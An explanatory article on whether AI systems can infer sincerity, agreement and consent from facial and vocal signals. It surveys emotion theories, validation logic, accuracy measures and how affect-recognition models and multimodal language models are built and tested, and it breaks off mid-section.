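# Can AI systems reliably infer human sincerity and consent from facial and vocal signals?

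## What does it mean to infer sincerity or consent from a face or a voice?

Affect recognition is software that assigns an emotional or mental state to a person from their face, voice, body or words. It comes from affective computing, a research field that treats emotion as something computers can measure. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) lists call-centre support, driver monitoring, social-media analytics and conversational assistants among the present uses of affect recognition. Most such systems output emotion words, such as "angry" or "sad". Some possible uses would also require the software to infer whether a person means what they say, agrees with a plan or permits an action.

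Suppose an assistant has drafted an email and asks the user, "Shall I send it?" The user says "fine" in a flat voice. The word ordinarily gives permission, but the tone might indicate that the user doesn't want the email sent. An assistant that scores voices has to treat the flatness either as evidence or as noise.

### From a sound to a permission

To get from the flat voice to a conclusion about permission, the software has to make four inferences:

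1. A movement or sound occurred. The user's pitch stayed nearly level on "fine".
2. It expresses a feeling. The level pitch comes from annoyance.
3. The feeling shows a belief or attitude. The user is annoyed because they do not want the email sent.
4. The attitude amounts to permission, or to a lack of it. The assistant may not send the email.

Specialists in educational testing examine chains of inference of this kind with a method developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain how it applies to the assessment of doctors and nurses. An examiner scores a performance, generalises from several scores to the whole test, extrapolates from the test to real practice, and then makes a decision about the candidate. Any of these steps may be unjustified. In *The interpretation-use argument*, Raymond, Dai and McAllister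 (2024) explain that the conclusion of one inference becomes the data for the next.

A mistake early in the chain therefore leaves the later inferences without support. Even modest error rates compound. If each of the four inferences were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The conclusion could still be true in some of the other cases, since the software may misread the voice of a user who is in fact reluctant. But the assistant would then be right by luck, and its data would not distinguish those cases from the rest.

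Detecting the sound is the easiest part. Noise or a poor microphone may spoil the measurement, but anyone with a good recording can check it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a large review of research on the face, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call such descriptions perceiver-independent. They recommend plain words like "smile" and "scowl" unless there is strong evidence that the movement reveals an emotion, because anyone who calls a movement an "expression of anger" has already assumed that the person is angry.

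Barrett and colleagues call inferring anger from a scowl a reverse inference, because it goes from an effect back to its supposed cause. It requires the probability that a person is angry given that they scowl, written p(anger | scowl). This can differ greatly from p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls, because people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Psychologists dispute how closely faces and voices track emotion, but the logic of the inference is the same on any theory.

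A feeling may also not show on the face. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the test condition that caused the most discomfort, a dynamic driving style with a pedestrian crossing. The emotion recognition software classified the faces of 15 of 24 participants as neutral throughout. The researchers compared its output with the visible expressions and found that it had not missed any apparent reaction. The software therefore detected facial movements correctly without revealing how most of the participants felt.

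Even if the software correctly detects annoyance in the flat "fine", the pitch of the voice does not identify what the user is annoyed about. The user may dislike the draft, may want it sent and resent the extra question, or may have just had a bad phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar case, in which an onlooker sees someone bow deeply and cannot tell from the bow alone whether the person is showing respect, has indigestion or is looking for a contact lens.

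Even reading a person's attitude correctly may not settle what the assistant is allowed to do. In *Permissive consent*, Manson compares three scenes in which a woman nods and offers a man her hand to kiss. In the first, she is free and knows who is asking. In the second, he has threatened to kill her, and in the third, he is impersonating her lover. She makes the same movement each time, but it gives permission only in the first scene. Permission also covers only certain acts. A train passenger who lets a stranger take the next seat has not agreed to lend her newspaper. Similarly, a user who says "fine" to one draft has not approved a later one.

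### Feelings, attitudes and acts

Distress is a strongly unpleasant feeling, such as fear, grief or pain. A person can feel it without deciding to and with no one else present. The other things a system might look for in the user's "fine" are not feelings, so evidence about feelings bears on them only indirectly.

Agreement is the attitude of accepting a statement or proposal, or the act of saying that one accepts it. A user can agree that an email makes the right points and still not want it sent.

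Endorsement is a more demanding attitude. A user endorses an assistant's action when they approve of that particular action and understand it well enough that they would still approve on reflection. Philosophers of autonomy have tried to explain what it is to endorse one's own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* report that Harry Frankfurt first appealed to a higher-order desire (a desire about one's desires) and later to a distinct attitude of "satisfaction". Gary Watson appealed instead to a judgment that the action makes sense in terms of one's values, and Michael Bratman to the fit between a person's motives and their policies. Someone may brighten at a suggestion and reject it after a minute's thought, and that momentary pleasure is not enough for endorsement on any of these accounts.

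Consent is permission that is valid only if an informed and competent person gives it voluntarily. It makes an action acceptable that would otherwise wrong that person. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is an attitude or an act, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, places this among the field's central questions. "Mentalists" such as Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that a mental act is enough, and that words and nods only communicate it. Manson replies that consent works by changing another person's reasons for acting, which a mental act alone cannot do. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that attitudes and behaviour can each create permissions, in different contexts.

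If consent is an act, the assistant with the email should look at what the user said and did. If it is an attitude, the user's voice is at best fallible evidence of it, at the end of the chain described above. On either view, an unhappy tone does not by itself cancel the user's stated agreement because, as Manson points out, people can consent reluctantly to the least bad of several poor options.

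Sincerity is a match between what a person expresses and what they believe, feel or intend. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) traces the standard philosophical account to John Searle. On this account, each kind of utterance expresses a particular state of mind, and the speaker is sincere if they have that state. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude. Anyone testing for sincerity therefore has to know what kind of utterance the speaker made before they know which state to look for. A gloomy voice, for example, is no evidence that a promise is insincere, because people can firmly intend to do things they dread.

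People can be wrong about their own attitudes, which complicates the standard account of sincerity. Eriksson imagines Michael, who wrongly believes that he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy". On the standard account he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking that his words express, even though he isn't trying to mislead anyone. On a rival account, speakers are sincere if they present themselves as they believe themselves to be, so Michael is sincere. Even someone who knew everything about his tastes would have to choose between the two accounts before judging his sincerity.

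A person can also consent without being sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise. Manson describes a similar case involving permission, in which a woman tells her boss to take her vintage motorcycle for a ride. She believes it doesn't work and plans to pretend to be surprised when it fails to start, but it does work, and the boss rides it. Her offer was insincere, but because she made it freely and meant the boss to believe it, Manson finds it hard to see how the boss has wronged her. Even a perfect sincerity detector would give the wrong answer about permission in this case.

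### Felt and perceived emotion

Testing such inferences requires a criterion, an independent fact to check the output against. A urine test can serve as the criterion for a claim about drug use, and a documented lie can serve for a claim about deception. Feelings have no criterion as solid, so researchers usually use either felt emotion, which is what a person reports feeling, or perceived emotion, which is what observers judge the person to feel. They often choose perceived emotion for practical reasons. In work on written text, according to *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), they can easily collect many readers' judgments through crowdsourcing.

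Results differ greatly depending on whether a model is tested against listeners' ratings or speakers' own. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast speech that listeners had rated, then tested them on recordings of people who had rated their own state straight after speaking. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For how calm or excited a speaker was, their audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For how negative or positive the speaker felt, most of the models scored around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

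Human listeners' ratings of the same recordings showed no agreement with the speakers' own ratings of excitement and only moderate agreement (0.35) on positive and negative feeling, so the software was not the main obstacle. Scores for positive and negative feeling rose to as much as 0.8 when the speaker talked about something of great personal significance. But the best of those scores came from a language model reading the transcript, so they reflect words more than tone. Agreement was also higher in a second collection of recordings, in which actors rated themselves after watching their own performances. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the delay before rating is the likely reason, and watching themselves on video did put the actors in something like an observer's position.

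Results are similar in other settings. In customer-service conversations, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that participants' labels for their own emotions agreed with outside annotators' labels at about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to describe people as they worked with a robot. Its descriptions scored 0.86 for similarity in meaning to observers' accounts and 0.69 for similarity to the users' own. The two scores come from separate studies, and the users reported their feelings only after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) looked only at moments when a person's underlying state differed from their outward display. GPT-5, an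 OpenAI model since superseded, named the underlying state correctly half the time, and 60% of the time when an analysis of each person's situation was added.

Self-report is also an imperfect criterion, as Michael and his cherries show. Inoshita argues that the person should nonetheless have the final say over what their emotion means. He models that meaning as the spread of labels a population of annotators would give, and shows that a realistic number of annotators is too few to determine how much disagreement would remain no matter how many people were asked. His conclusion about authority also depends on an explicit moral premise, that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover. The statistical point holds without that premise. A model that outputs "annoyed" with 95% confidence may be well calibrated to its training labels, but that confidence is not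 evidence that it has recovered whether the user was annoyed or what the annoyance meant.

### Measuring accuracy

Once a tester has a criterion, counting errors is simple. In a hypothetical test, an assistant asks "Shall I send it?" about an email and gets 100 replies of "fine". A detector flags the replies that sound reluctant. Each user then says privately whether they wanted the email sent, and that answer is the criterion.

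| | Did not want it sent | Wanted it sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as reluctant | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases (reluctant users), here 20 of 100, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 36, or 44%. So most of the users this detector flags wanted the email sent. Positive predictive value would be lower still if fewer users were reluctant, even if the detector did not change.

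These measures correspond to two probabilities that Barrett and colleagues distinguish. Sensitivity is the probability of the sign given the state, like p(scowl | anger). Positive predictive value is the probability of the state given the sign, like p(anger | scowl), which is what an assistant needs when it has only the voice. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. The detector in the table is right 76 times in 100, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right 80 times but would catch no reluctant users.

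Reliability means getting the same answer on repetition, and validity means getting the right answer. Software that labels the same recording "reluctant" on every run is perfectly reliable and may be wrong on every run. Agreement among human judges has the same weakness, since, as Barrett and colleagues put it, a group can consistently believe something that is wrong. (They also use "reliability" in a second sense, for how regularly a movement accompanies an emotion, which is closer to sensitivity.)

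A test can be valid for one use but not another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. It remains useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, evidence that a voice model matches listeners' ratings supports using it to predict how a user will sound to other people. A developer who wants the assistant to use the model's output to decide whether to send an email needs evidence about what users wanted and what they had permitted.

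## Do faces and voices show what people feel?

Psychologists have argued for about a century over what facial movements and vocal sounds reveal about feelings. They all agree that people sometimes scowl in anger and smile in happiness, but they disagree about how often this happens, why there are so many exceptions, and how much an observer can infer about a person's feelings from their face.

### Two theories of emotion

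Basic emotion theory is the view that a small set of emotions each have a characteristic, largely universal expression. Its best-known proponents are the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard. In their view, emotions such as fear and disgust evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with common threats. According to *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025), theorists agree on at least five basic emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Ekman's well-known list of six adds surprise.

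Basic emotion theorists expect expressions to vary around a typical face, or prototype, which for anger combines lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Researchers describe such faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Coders use it to record visible movements, called action units, such as a raised cheek, without interpreting them. When an angry person smiles instead of scowling, these theorists usually conclude that a separate process has altered the prototype. The person may be suppressing the scowl or following a "display rule", a social convention about which emotions to show in company.

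According to constructionist theory, the brain assembles each instance of emotion from context, bodily state and learned concepts, so expressions vary. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett first proposed the most developed version, the theory of constructed emotion, in 2006. On her account, the brain's main job is to regulate the body. It senses the body's internal state and interprets it using concepts learned from past experience. A pounding heart might be part of fear on a dark street and of excitement at a concert. Angry people therefore need not all make the same expression. Barrett and colleagues point out that someone who is angry at an obstacle may deal with it better by scowling on one occasion and by smiling or laughing on another.

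Both theories allow for an angry person who smiles. Basic emotion theorists would say the smile covers or replaces anger's normal signal, while constructionists would say it is one of the ways people express anger.

### Matching faces to words

The classic evidence for basic emotion theory comes from studies in which viewers see photographs of posed faces and choose the matching emotion word from a short list. In the late 1960s, Ekman and Friesen ran a variant of this test with the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea who had seen little Western media. They told each person a short emotional story and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. Most people picked the predicted face, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

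Ekman also asked Fore people to show how their faces would look in such stories. He then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. Barrett and colleagues report that the students chose the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry and 46% of the disgusted. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students did no better than chance on surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

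These results suggest that people in very different societies share some beliefs about what emotional faces look like. But choosing from a list raises agreement. If a viewer has to match six words to six faces, one to each, and knows only three of the answers, she will on average get one more right by guessing. She then scores 67% while knowing half the answers. The list also prompts viewers to think about emotion in the first place. A viewer who would have said "he is looking at something far away" has to choose "fear" or "surprise" if the list offers nothing else.

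Viewers agree less about what a face shows when they can describe it in their own words. Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence on reliability, meaning how consistently viewers gave a face the predicted label, and specificity, meaning how far viewers reserved that label for that face. The reviewers counted a rate of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They adapted these thresholds from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner is a leading defender of basic emotion theory, so it is hard to argue that the thresholds are biased against it.

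| Who judged the faces | Task | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries | Choose from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries | Use own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Adults in remote communities, before 2008 | Choose from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in remote communities, after 2008 | Choose from a list | Weak to moderate | Unsupported |
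| Adults in remote communities, before 2008 | Use own words | Unsupported to strong | Variable |
| Adults in remote communities, after 2008 | Use own words | Unsupported | Unsupported |

In one of the newer studies, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed Trobriand Islanders photographs Ekman had taken of the Fore, who also live in Papua New Guinea, going about their day. Ekman had assigned the faces to emotions knowing the situation in each picture. The islanders' labels did not match Ekman's more often than expected by chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. In another study, Trobrianders interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Western viewers call fear, as a threat to do harm.

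Other communities have given similar results. Van Heijst and colleagues report that when researchers asked people to sort photographs of faces into piles, Americans' piles matched the Western emotion categories better than those of people from a remote society. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who collect much of their food from the wild. The studies found little evidence that the Hadza read emotions in faces in a universal way.

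Even perfect agreement among viewers would not show whether faces reveal feelings. The people in the photographs were usually posing, and often did not feel the emotion they displayed. To find out, researchers have to record people when they actually feel emotions.

### What faces do during emotion

In a typical experiment of this kind, participants watch a film clip or experience an event that the researchers expect to cause an emotion. They say what they feel, and coders record how their faces move. The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues covered many such experiments, along with the studies of viewers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, it drew on more than 1,000 published findings. The review focused on the six emotions on Ekman's list and looked at adults, infants, people blind from birth and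 people in remote communities. Two of the five reviewers, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published studies that treated posed faces as the expressions of emotions, and the review lists those studies among its examples of the problem.

The reviewers asked whether people usually scowl when they are angry, whether they seldom scowl when they are not angry, and whether both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations. They say studies almost never address validity, because there is no objective way to identify an emotion without relying on someone's judgment.

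A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face, such as a scowl when angry or a smile when happy, in 22% of emotional episodes. The averages for single emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. Other studies measured whether stronger emotion went with a stronger expression. The average correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which means the two measures share only about 10% of their variation. These figures are on the high side because they include studies that counted part of a predicted face. In an earlier version of the analysis, counting only complete faces lowered the results.

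The review describes two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match and so had good reason to be happy. These studies help answer a possible objection from basic emotion theorists, that film clips in a laboratory cause only mild emotion. Many psychologists have taken the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, as a sign of real happiness. In the first study, 8 of 55 winners produced one, and in the second, 25 of 119 did. All eight smiles in the first study occurred while the fighter was interacting with someone. Whether winners were engaging with an audience predicted their smiles better than their own reports of happiness did.

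Display rules, the social conventions about showing emotion, are another possible explanation for the missing expressions. Infants offer a test because they cannot follow such rules. In a 1983 experiment, researchers repeatedly gave seven-month-old babies a cookie and took it away. The babies scowled when they lost the cookie, and the researchers reported expressions of anger. Members of the same team later concluded that such movements accompany distress in general. The review found that infants' faces match specific emotions weakly or not at all. Babies are an imperfect test, though, because they have little control over their facial muscles. For example, newborns can look surprised because opening their mouths raises their eyebrows.

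It may not matter in practice which explanation is right. If an angry man's face is calm, an observer will miss his anger whether the man is hiding a scowl or his anger didn't produce one.

People match the prototypes better when they pose. Researchers have asked students in countries including China, Gabon, India and the United States to show how they express various emotions. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the prototypes moderately to strongly, well above the rates in real emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posed faces may reflect people's beliefs about expression, which may differ from what their faces do when they feel an emotion.

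Much less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make a face without having the emotion. This gap makes it hard to judge how likely a scowl is to come from anger. For example, a person might be angry in 100 of the 2,000 moments in her day and scowl in 35 of those 100, the top of the range in the meta-analysis. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 95 scowls, and only 27% of her scowls come from anger. If she scowls in just 1% of the other moments, the figure is 65%. We don't yet know from current research which figure is closer to the truth.

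Other bodily responses do not seem to show which emotion a person feels either. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of heart rate, sweating, breathing and similar responses during emotion. Average responses rose on about 59% of the measures, but the pattern did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Sweating, for example, can increase, decrease or stay the same during anger. Van Heijst and colleagues accept that nobody has found a bodily pattern for anger as a whole, but they cite evidence of patterns for narrower types, such as anger in self-defence. If they are right, a system that measured bodily responses would need to look for those types rather than for anger in general.

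### What actors do with a detailed scene

Asking someone to "look sad" encourages a stereotyped expression, which may explain why posed faces are so uniform. Le Mau, Hoemann, Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, tried to avoid this problem by using published photographs of professional actors, each playing a detailed scene that the photographer had described without emotion words. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

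Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes the study's design. The researchers kept 604 of 731 photographs, leaving out those in which the face was hard to analyse. A group of 839 volunteers read the scenes without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each scene evoked each of 13 emotions. Three experts then coded the actors' facial movements. If anger had a standard expression, the actors should have made similar faces in the scenes that volunteers rated as evoking anger.

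The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, and the other ten emotions less consistently. The researchers then had 842 people rate the faces alone and 845 rate each face together with its scene. Ratings of the face alone did not reliably match ratings of the pair, which depended mainly on the scene.

The study is a limited test of felt emotion because the actors were performing and nobody asked them what they felt. A scene can also call for several emotions at once, and giving it a single label makes the faces in that category look more varied. But the study does show that skilled performers, who need audiences to believe them, do not rely on one face per emotion.

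### What listeners hear

Most research on the voice has concerned prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech. This research too began with actors. In a 1996 study by Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer, 12 actors spoke meaningless sentences in 14 emotions. Listeners chose the intended emotion from a list 48% of the time, compared with about 7% expected from guessing. They recognised hot anger 78% of the time but disgust only 15%.

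Some of this skill carries across languages. In a 2001 study by Scherer, Banse and Harald Wallbott, listeners in nine countries heard German actors speak nonsense in four emotions and a neutral voice. The listeners were right 66% of the time overall, ranging from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. They made similar mistakes everywhere, which suggests that people share some rules for interpreting voices. But accuracy tended to fall as the listeners' language became less like German, so part of the skill is probably learned. These experiments gave listeners a list to choose from, which raises scores for voices as it does for faces.

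Spontaneous speech is harder to study because researchers can't assign the emotion in advance. Patrik Juslin, Petri Laukka and Tanja Bänziger gathered 1,877 clips of acted and spontaneous speech for *The Mirror to Our Soul?* (2018). The two kinds differed acoustically, and listeners rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional. Intense spontaneous speech conveyed specific emotions about as well as acted speech had in earlier research, but milder spontaneous speech, like most of what people say to an assistant, conveyed them less clearly.

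Listeners can judge arousal (how calm or excited a speaker is) more easily than valence (how negative or positive the speaker feels). Excitement changes a person's breathing and tightens the muscles of the larynx, which tends to make speech louder, faster and higher. Rage and delight can both have this effect, so listeners can tell from a loud, high voice that a speaker is worked up, but not whether the speaker is pleased. To judge valence, they depend more on subtle differences in voice quality and on the words.

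But "easier" mainly means that listeners agree with each other and that their ratings follow the sound of the voice. Those ratings may differ from what speakers report, as they did for excitement in the study by El-Tawil and colleagues. A speaker can feel agitated and sound calm, so a system that measures vocal arousal accurately may be measuring how excited someone sounds rather than how excited they feel.

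### Was the test too narrow?

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that both camps have spent too long testing six emotions against six stereotyped faces. In 2017 they collected people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos, and from these distinguished 27 kinds of experience, including awe, craving and nostalgia, with no sharp boundaries between them. They and their colleagues later extended the approach to the voice and found that listeners distinguished 24 emotions in 2,032 brief sounds such as laughs, sighs and gasps. If emotions are this varied, low scores for six prototypes may be a poor measure of how much information expressions carry.

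Cowen, who also founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expressions, tested this idea with Keltner and other colleagues in a 2021 paper in *Nature*. They used a neural network to score 16 facial expressions in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that people in different societies make some similar faces in similar situations. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, so the study does not show that their faces matched their feelings.

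In a 2024 study by the same group, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched evocative videos and reported what they felt. The study analysed 45,231 recordings of their reactions. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience. Similar movements went with similar experiences across the regions, although people in Japan made many of them at a different intensity.

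This study is some of the best evidence that faces carry more information about felt emotion than six prototypes can capture, but it is evidence about averages. With 45,231 independent recordings, a correlation of about 0.01 would be statistically distinguishable from zero. The real associations may be much stronger, but researchers can establish that a pattern exists across many recordings without being able to tell what one person feels from their face. The study also found very large differences between individuals in how they experienced the videos.

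### Can the two theories be reconciled?

van Heijst and colleagues propose that the two camps are explaining different things. On their reading, basic emotion theory is about emotion, meaning the body's evolved response to a situation. Constructionist theory is about feeling, the conscious experience a person has. They concede that the evidence on facial expressions comes mostly from posed or acted faces. But they also point to signs of automatic emotional responses. In an experiment from 2000, people saw happy and angry faces for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice them. Their own facial muscles still reacted differently to the two.

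If this proposal is right, people could have an emotion without feeling it. When affect recognition software labels a user "angry" and the user denies it, the software might have detected a bodily response that the user does not consciously feel. The user's own report would then be the wrong way to check the software's accuracy. But a developer could use the same argument to excuse any mistake, unless some other measure showed that the anger was there, and Siegel's results suggest that no such bodily measure exists yet.

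Constructionists reject the proposal. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing emotion into an objective bodily state and a subjective feeling misrepresents their theory. They consider the two theories irreconcilable because each starts from different assumptions and requires different methods of evaluation. It is therefore hard to see how a single experiment could settle the dispute, since each side could object to how the other defined and measured emotion.

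### Has machine learning settled the question?

Some scientists hoped machine learning would settle the question, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). A computer could examine far more faces than a person could and might find the true categories of emotion in the data. A 2026 paper from Barrett's group in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* argues that this did not happen, because the machine-learning studies reproduced their designers' assumptions.

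In supervised learning, people label examples with a fixed set of categories, and the program learns to assign those labels to new examples. A program that has learned six emotion words will sort every face into those six, whether or not emotions come in six kinds. In 2005, emotion recognition software scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The scores add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a state outside the software's list. The program was doing the same forced-choice task as Ekman's viewers. *Labels and Emotions*, a history of the field, argues that the psychology of expression was so compatible with machine learning because both relied on face images and emotion labels.

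Assumptions can also enter through the analysis. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) revisited a study that had linked patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. The original researchers had compared each person's brain activity with ratings averaged over a group, which treats differences between people's experiences as noise. The new analysis, which made few assumptions about how the data would vary, did not find the original links but did find large differences between individuals.

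This criticism applies to constructionists too. Their theory predicted variation, and they chose a method that allowed variation to appear. A method with few assumptions can also miss a weak pattern that a supervised method would find. The 2025 reanalysis itself recommends testing a hypothesis with several methods before taking it seriously. The criticism also doesn't account for all of Cowen and Keltner's results. Training a network on biased labels would not by itself produce a correlation between people's facial expressions and the feelings they report in three regions.

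The two camps agree more on the practical question than on the theory. Keltner and his colleague Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Barrett and colleagues say that facial movements are not meaningless and that people scowl in anger more often than chance. Both sides therefore accept that an expression can change the probability that a person is angry but cannot establish it on its own. They still disagree about whether a system that also had information about the person, the situation and what had just happened would identify a distinct emotion with its own signal or only make a more accurate guess about that one occasion.

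## What do affect-recognition systems measure, and whom do they misread?

Affect recognition software converts a recording into numbers and uses them to assign an emotion. Developers usually test it by checking how often its output matches the labels people gave the same recordings, so the result depends on who gave the labels and what question they were answering.

### From a recording to a label

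Software that analyses faces first locates the face in the image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then crops and rotates the picture so that all faces have roughly the same size and position. A hand over the mouth or a strong shadow can spoil these steps and every later one.

Some systems next score action units. For a smile, they might report strongly raised lip corners and moderately raised cheeks, which a second program converts into an emotion word. Other systems use a neural network trained to go straight from the pixels to the word. A human coder can check action-unit scores without accepting the interpretation, but has no separate measurement to check when a network outputs only "happy".

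Voice software developed in a similar way. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that measured prosodic features such as pitch and loudness directly, summarised them over the utterance, and passed the summaries to a classifier. Researchers never found a set of these features that distinguishes emotions reliably across speakers, sentences and speaking rates.

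Most recent systems start from a large speech model, such as HuBERT or WavLM, that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. The model converts each short slice of sound into a long list of numbers, called a learned representation. A developer can average these lists over a clip and train a small classifier on the result. But the representation encodes both tone and words, so a classifier that appears to detect anger in the tone may be relying partly on vocabulary.

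A system with several channels also has to combine them. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditional methods. The developer can join the measurements from face, voice and words before classifying them, or classify each channel separately and merge the results. Newer systems learn from labelled examples how to combine the channels. Every method needs a way to weight the face against the voice when they suggest different emotions.

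Affect-recognition systems output either a category, such as "angry", or a position on numerical scales. The usual scales are valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how energized the person seems) and dominance (how much in control the person seems). Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and agitated but differ in dominance. If someone answers a flat "fine" when asked whether to send an email, the system might output "neutral, 70%" or slightly negative valence with low arousal. Neither format can represent whether the person wants the email sent.

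### Asking a language model

Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound as well as text, can do affect recognition without a purpose-built classifier. An encoder converts the image or recording into a form the model can process alongside a written prompt, and the model answers in text.

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of 35 speech collections in 15 languages and a standard set of prompts. The basic prompt describes the model as a speech emotion recognition system, lists the allowed emotions and requires exactly one. Optional instructions are to transcribe the words, describe the pitch and pauses, or explain the reasoning. A program extracts the final label and counts an unusable answer as wrong.

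The benchmark's main measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each emotion, then averages across emotions, so rare ones count as much as common ones. With Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points on 11 of the 35 collections. Asking the model for a transcript usually lowered its score on acted speech, in which actors often say the same sentence in every emotion, but raised it on six of the seven collections of less controlled speech, where the words carry information. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to test again.

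Other systems split the job between models. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), Han, Gao and colleagues used one model to list emotional clues in a video and another to list clues in its sound. A third model took both lists and the subtitles, and described the emotions in free text rather than choosing from a fixed set. In tests of 19 models, combining video, sound and subtitles worked best, and video was the most useful of the three.

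These models seem to use some of the same internal units to recognize emotions in faces and voices. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the units in three models that were most active for a particular emotion. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, average recognition of facial emotions was 60%. Switching off the 0.5% of units most associated with an emotion cut recognition of that emotion to 35% on average and left the other emotions at about 63%. Units identified from voices also affected recognition of faces, and vice versa. This suggests that the models have an internal representation of "anger" that they use for both faces and voices. The experiment does not show that this representation tracks what people feel, because observers labeled the faces and voices.

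### Whose label counts as correct?

Labels come from three sources. In acted collections, the label is usually the emotion the actor was asked to perform. In collections of podcasts or television, annotators watch or listen and vote on the emotion. In a few collections, the speakers report what they felt.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the emotions speakers were told to perform with the emotions listeners heard. It used 6,902 clips of 431 Italian speakers performing seven emotions, with five listeners judging each clip. Single judgments matched the instructed emotion 66% of the time. The most common of the five answers matched it 79% of the time, because voting cancels out some individual mistakes. Match rates ranged from 92% for neutral speech to 67% for fear, which listeners often heard as sadness.

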